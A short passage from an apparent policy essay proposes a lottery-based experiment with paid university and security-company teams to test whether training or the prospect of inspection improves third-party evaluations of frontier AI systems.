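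There may not be 36 established evaluation firms to recruit, but small teams from universities and security companies could take part. At $50,000 per team, the fees would total $1.8 million, about the cost of three to six of the basic frontier audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. The researchers should also invite a few experienced evaluators, outside the lottery, to test whether a two-week course and an exam can substitute for years of practice. If training made little difference but the prospect of inspection improved evaluations, regulators could keep entry cheap and spend money on repeating evaluators' work instead.
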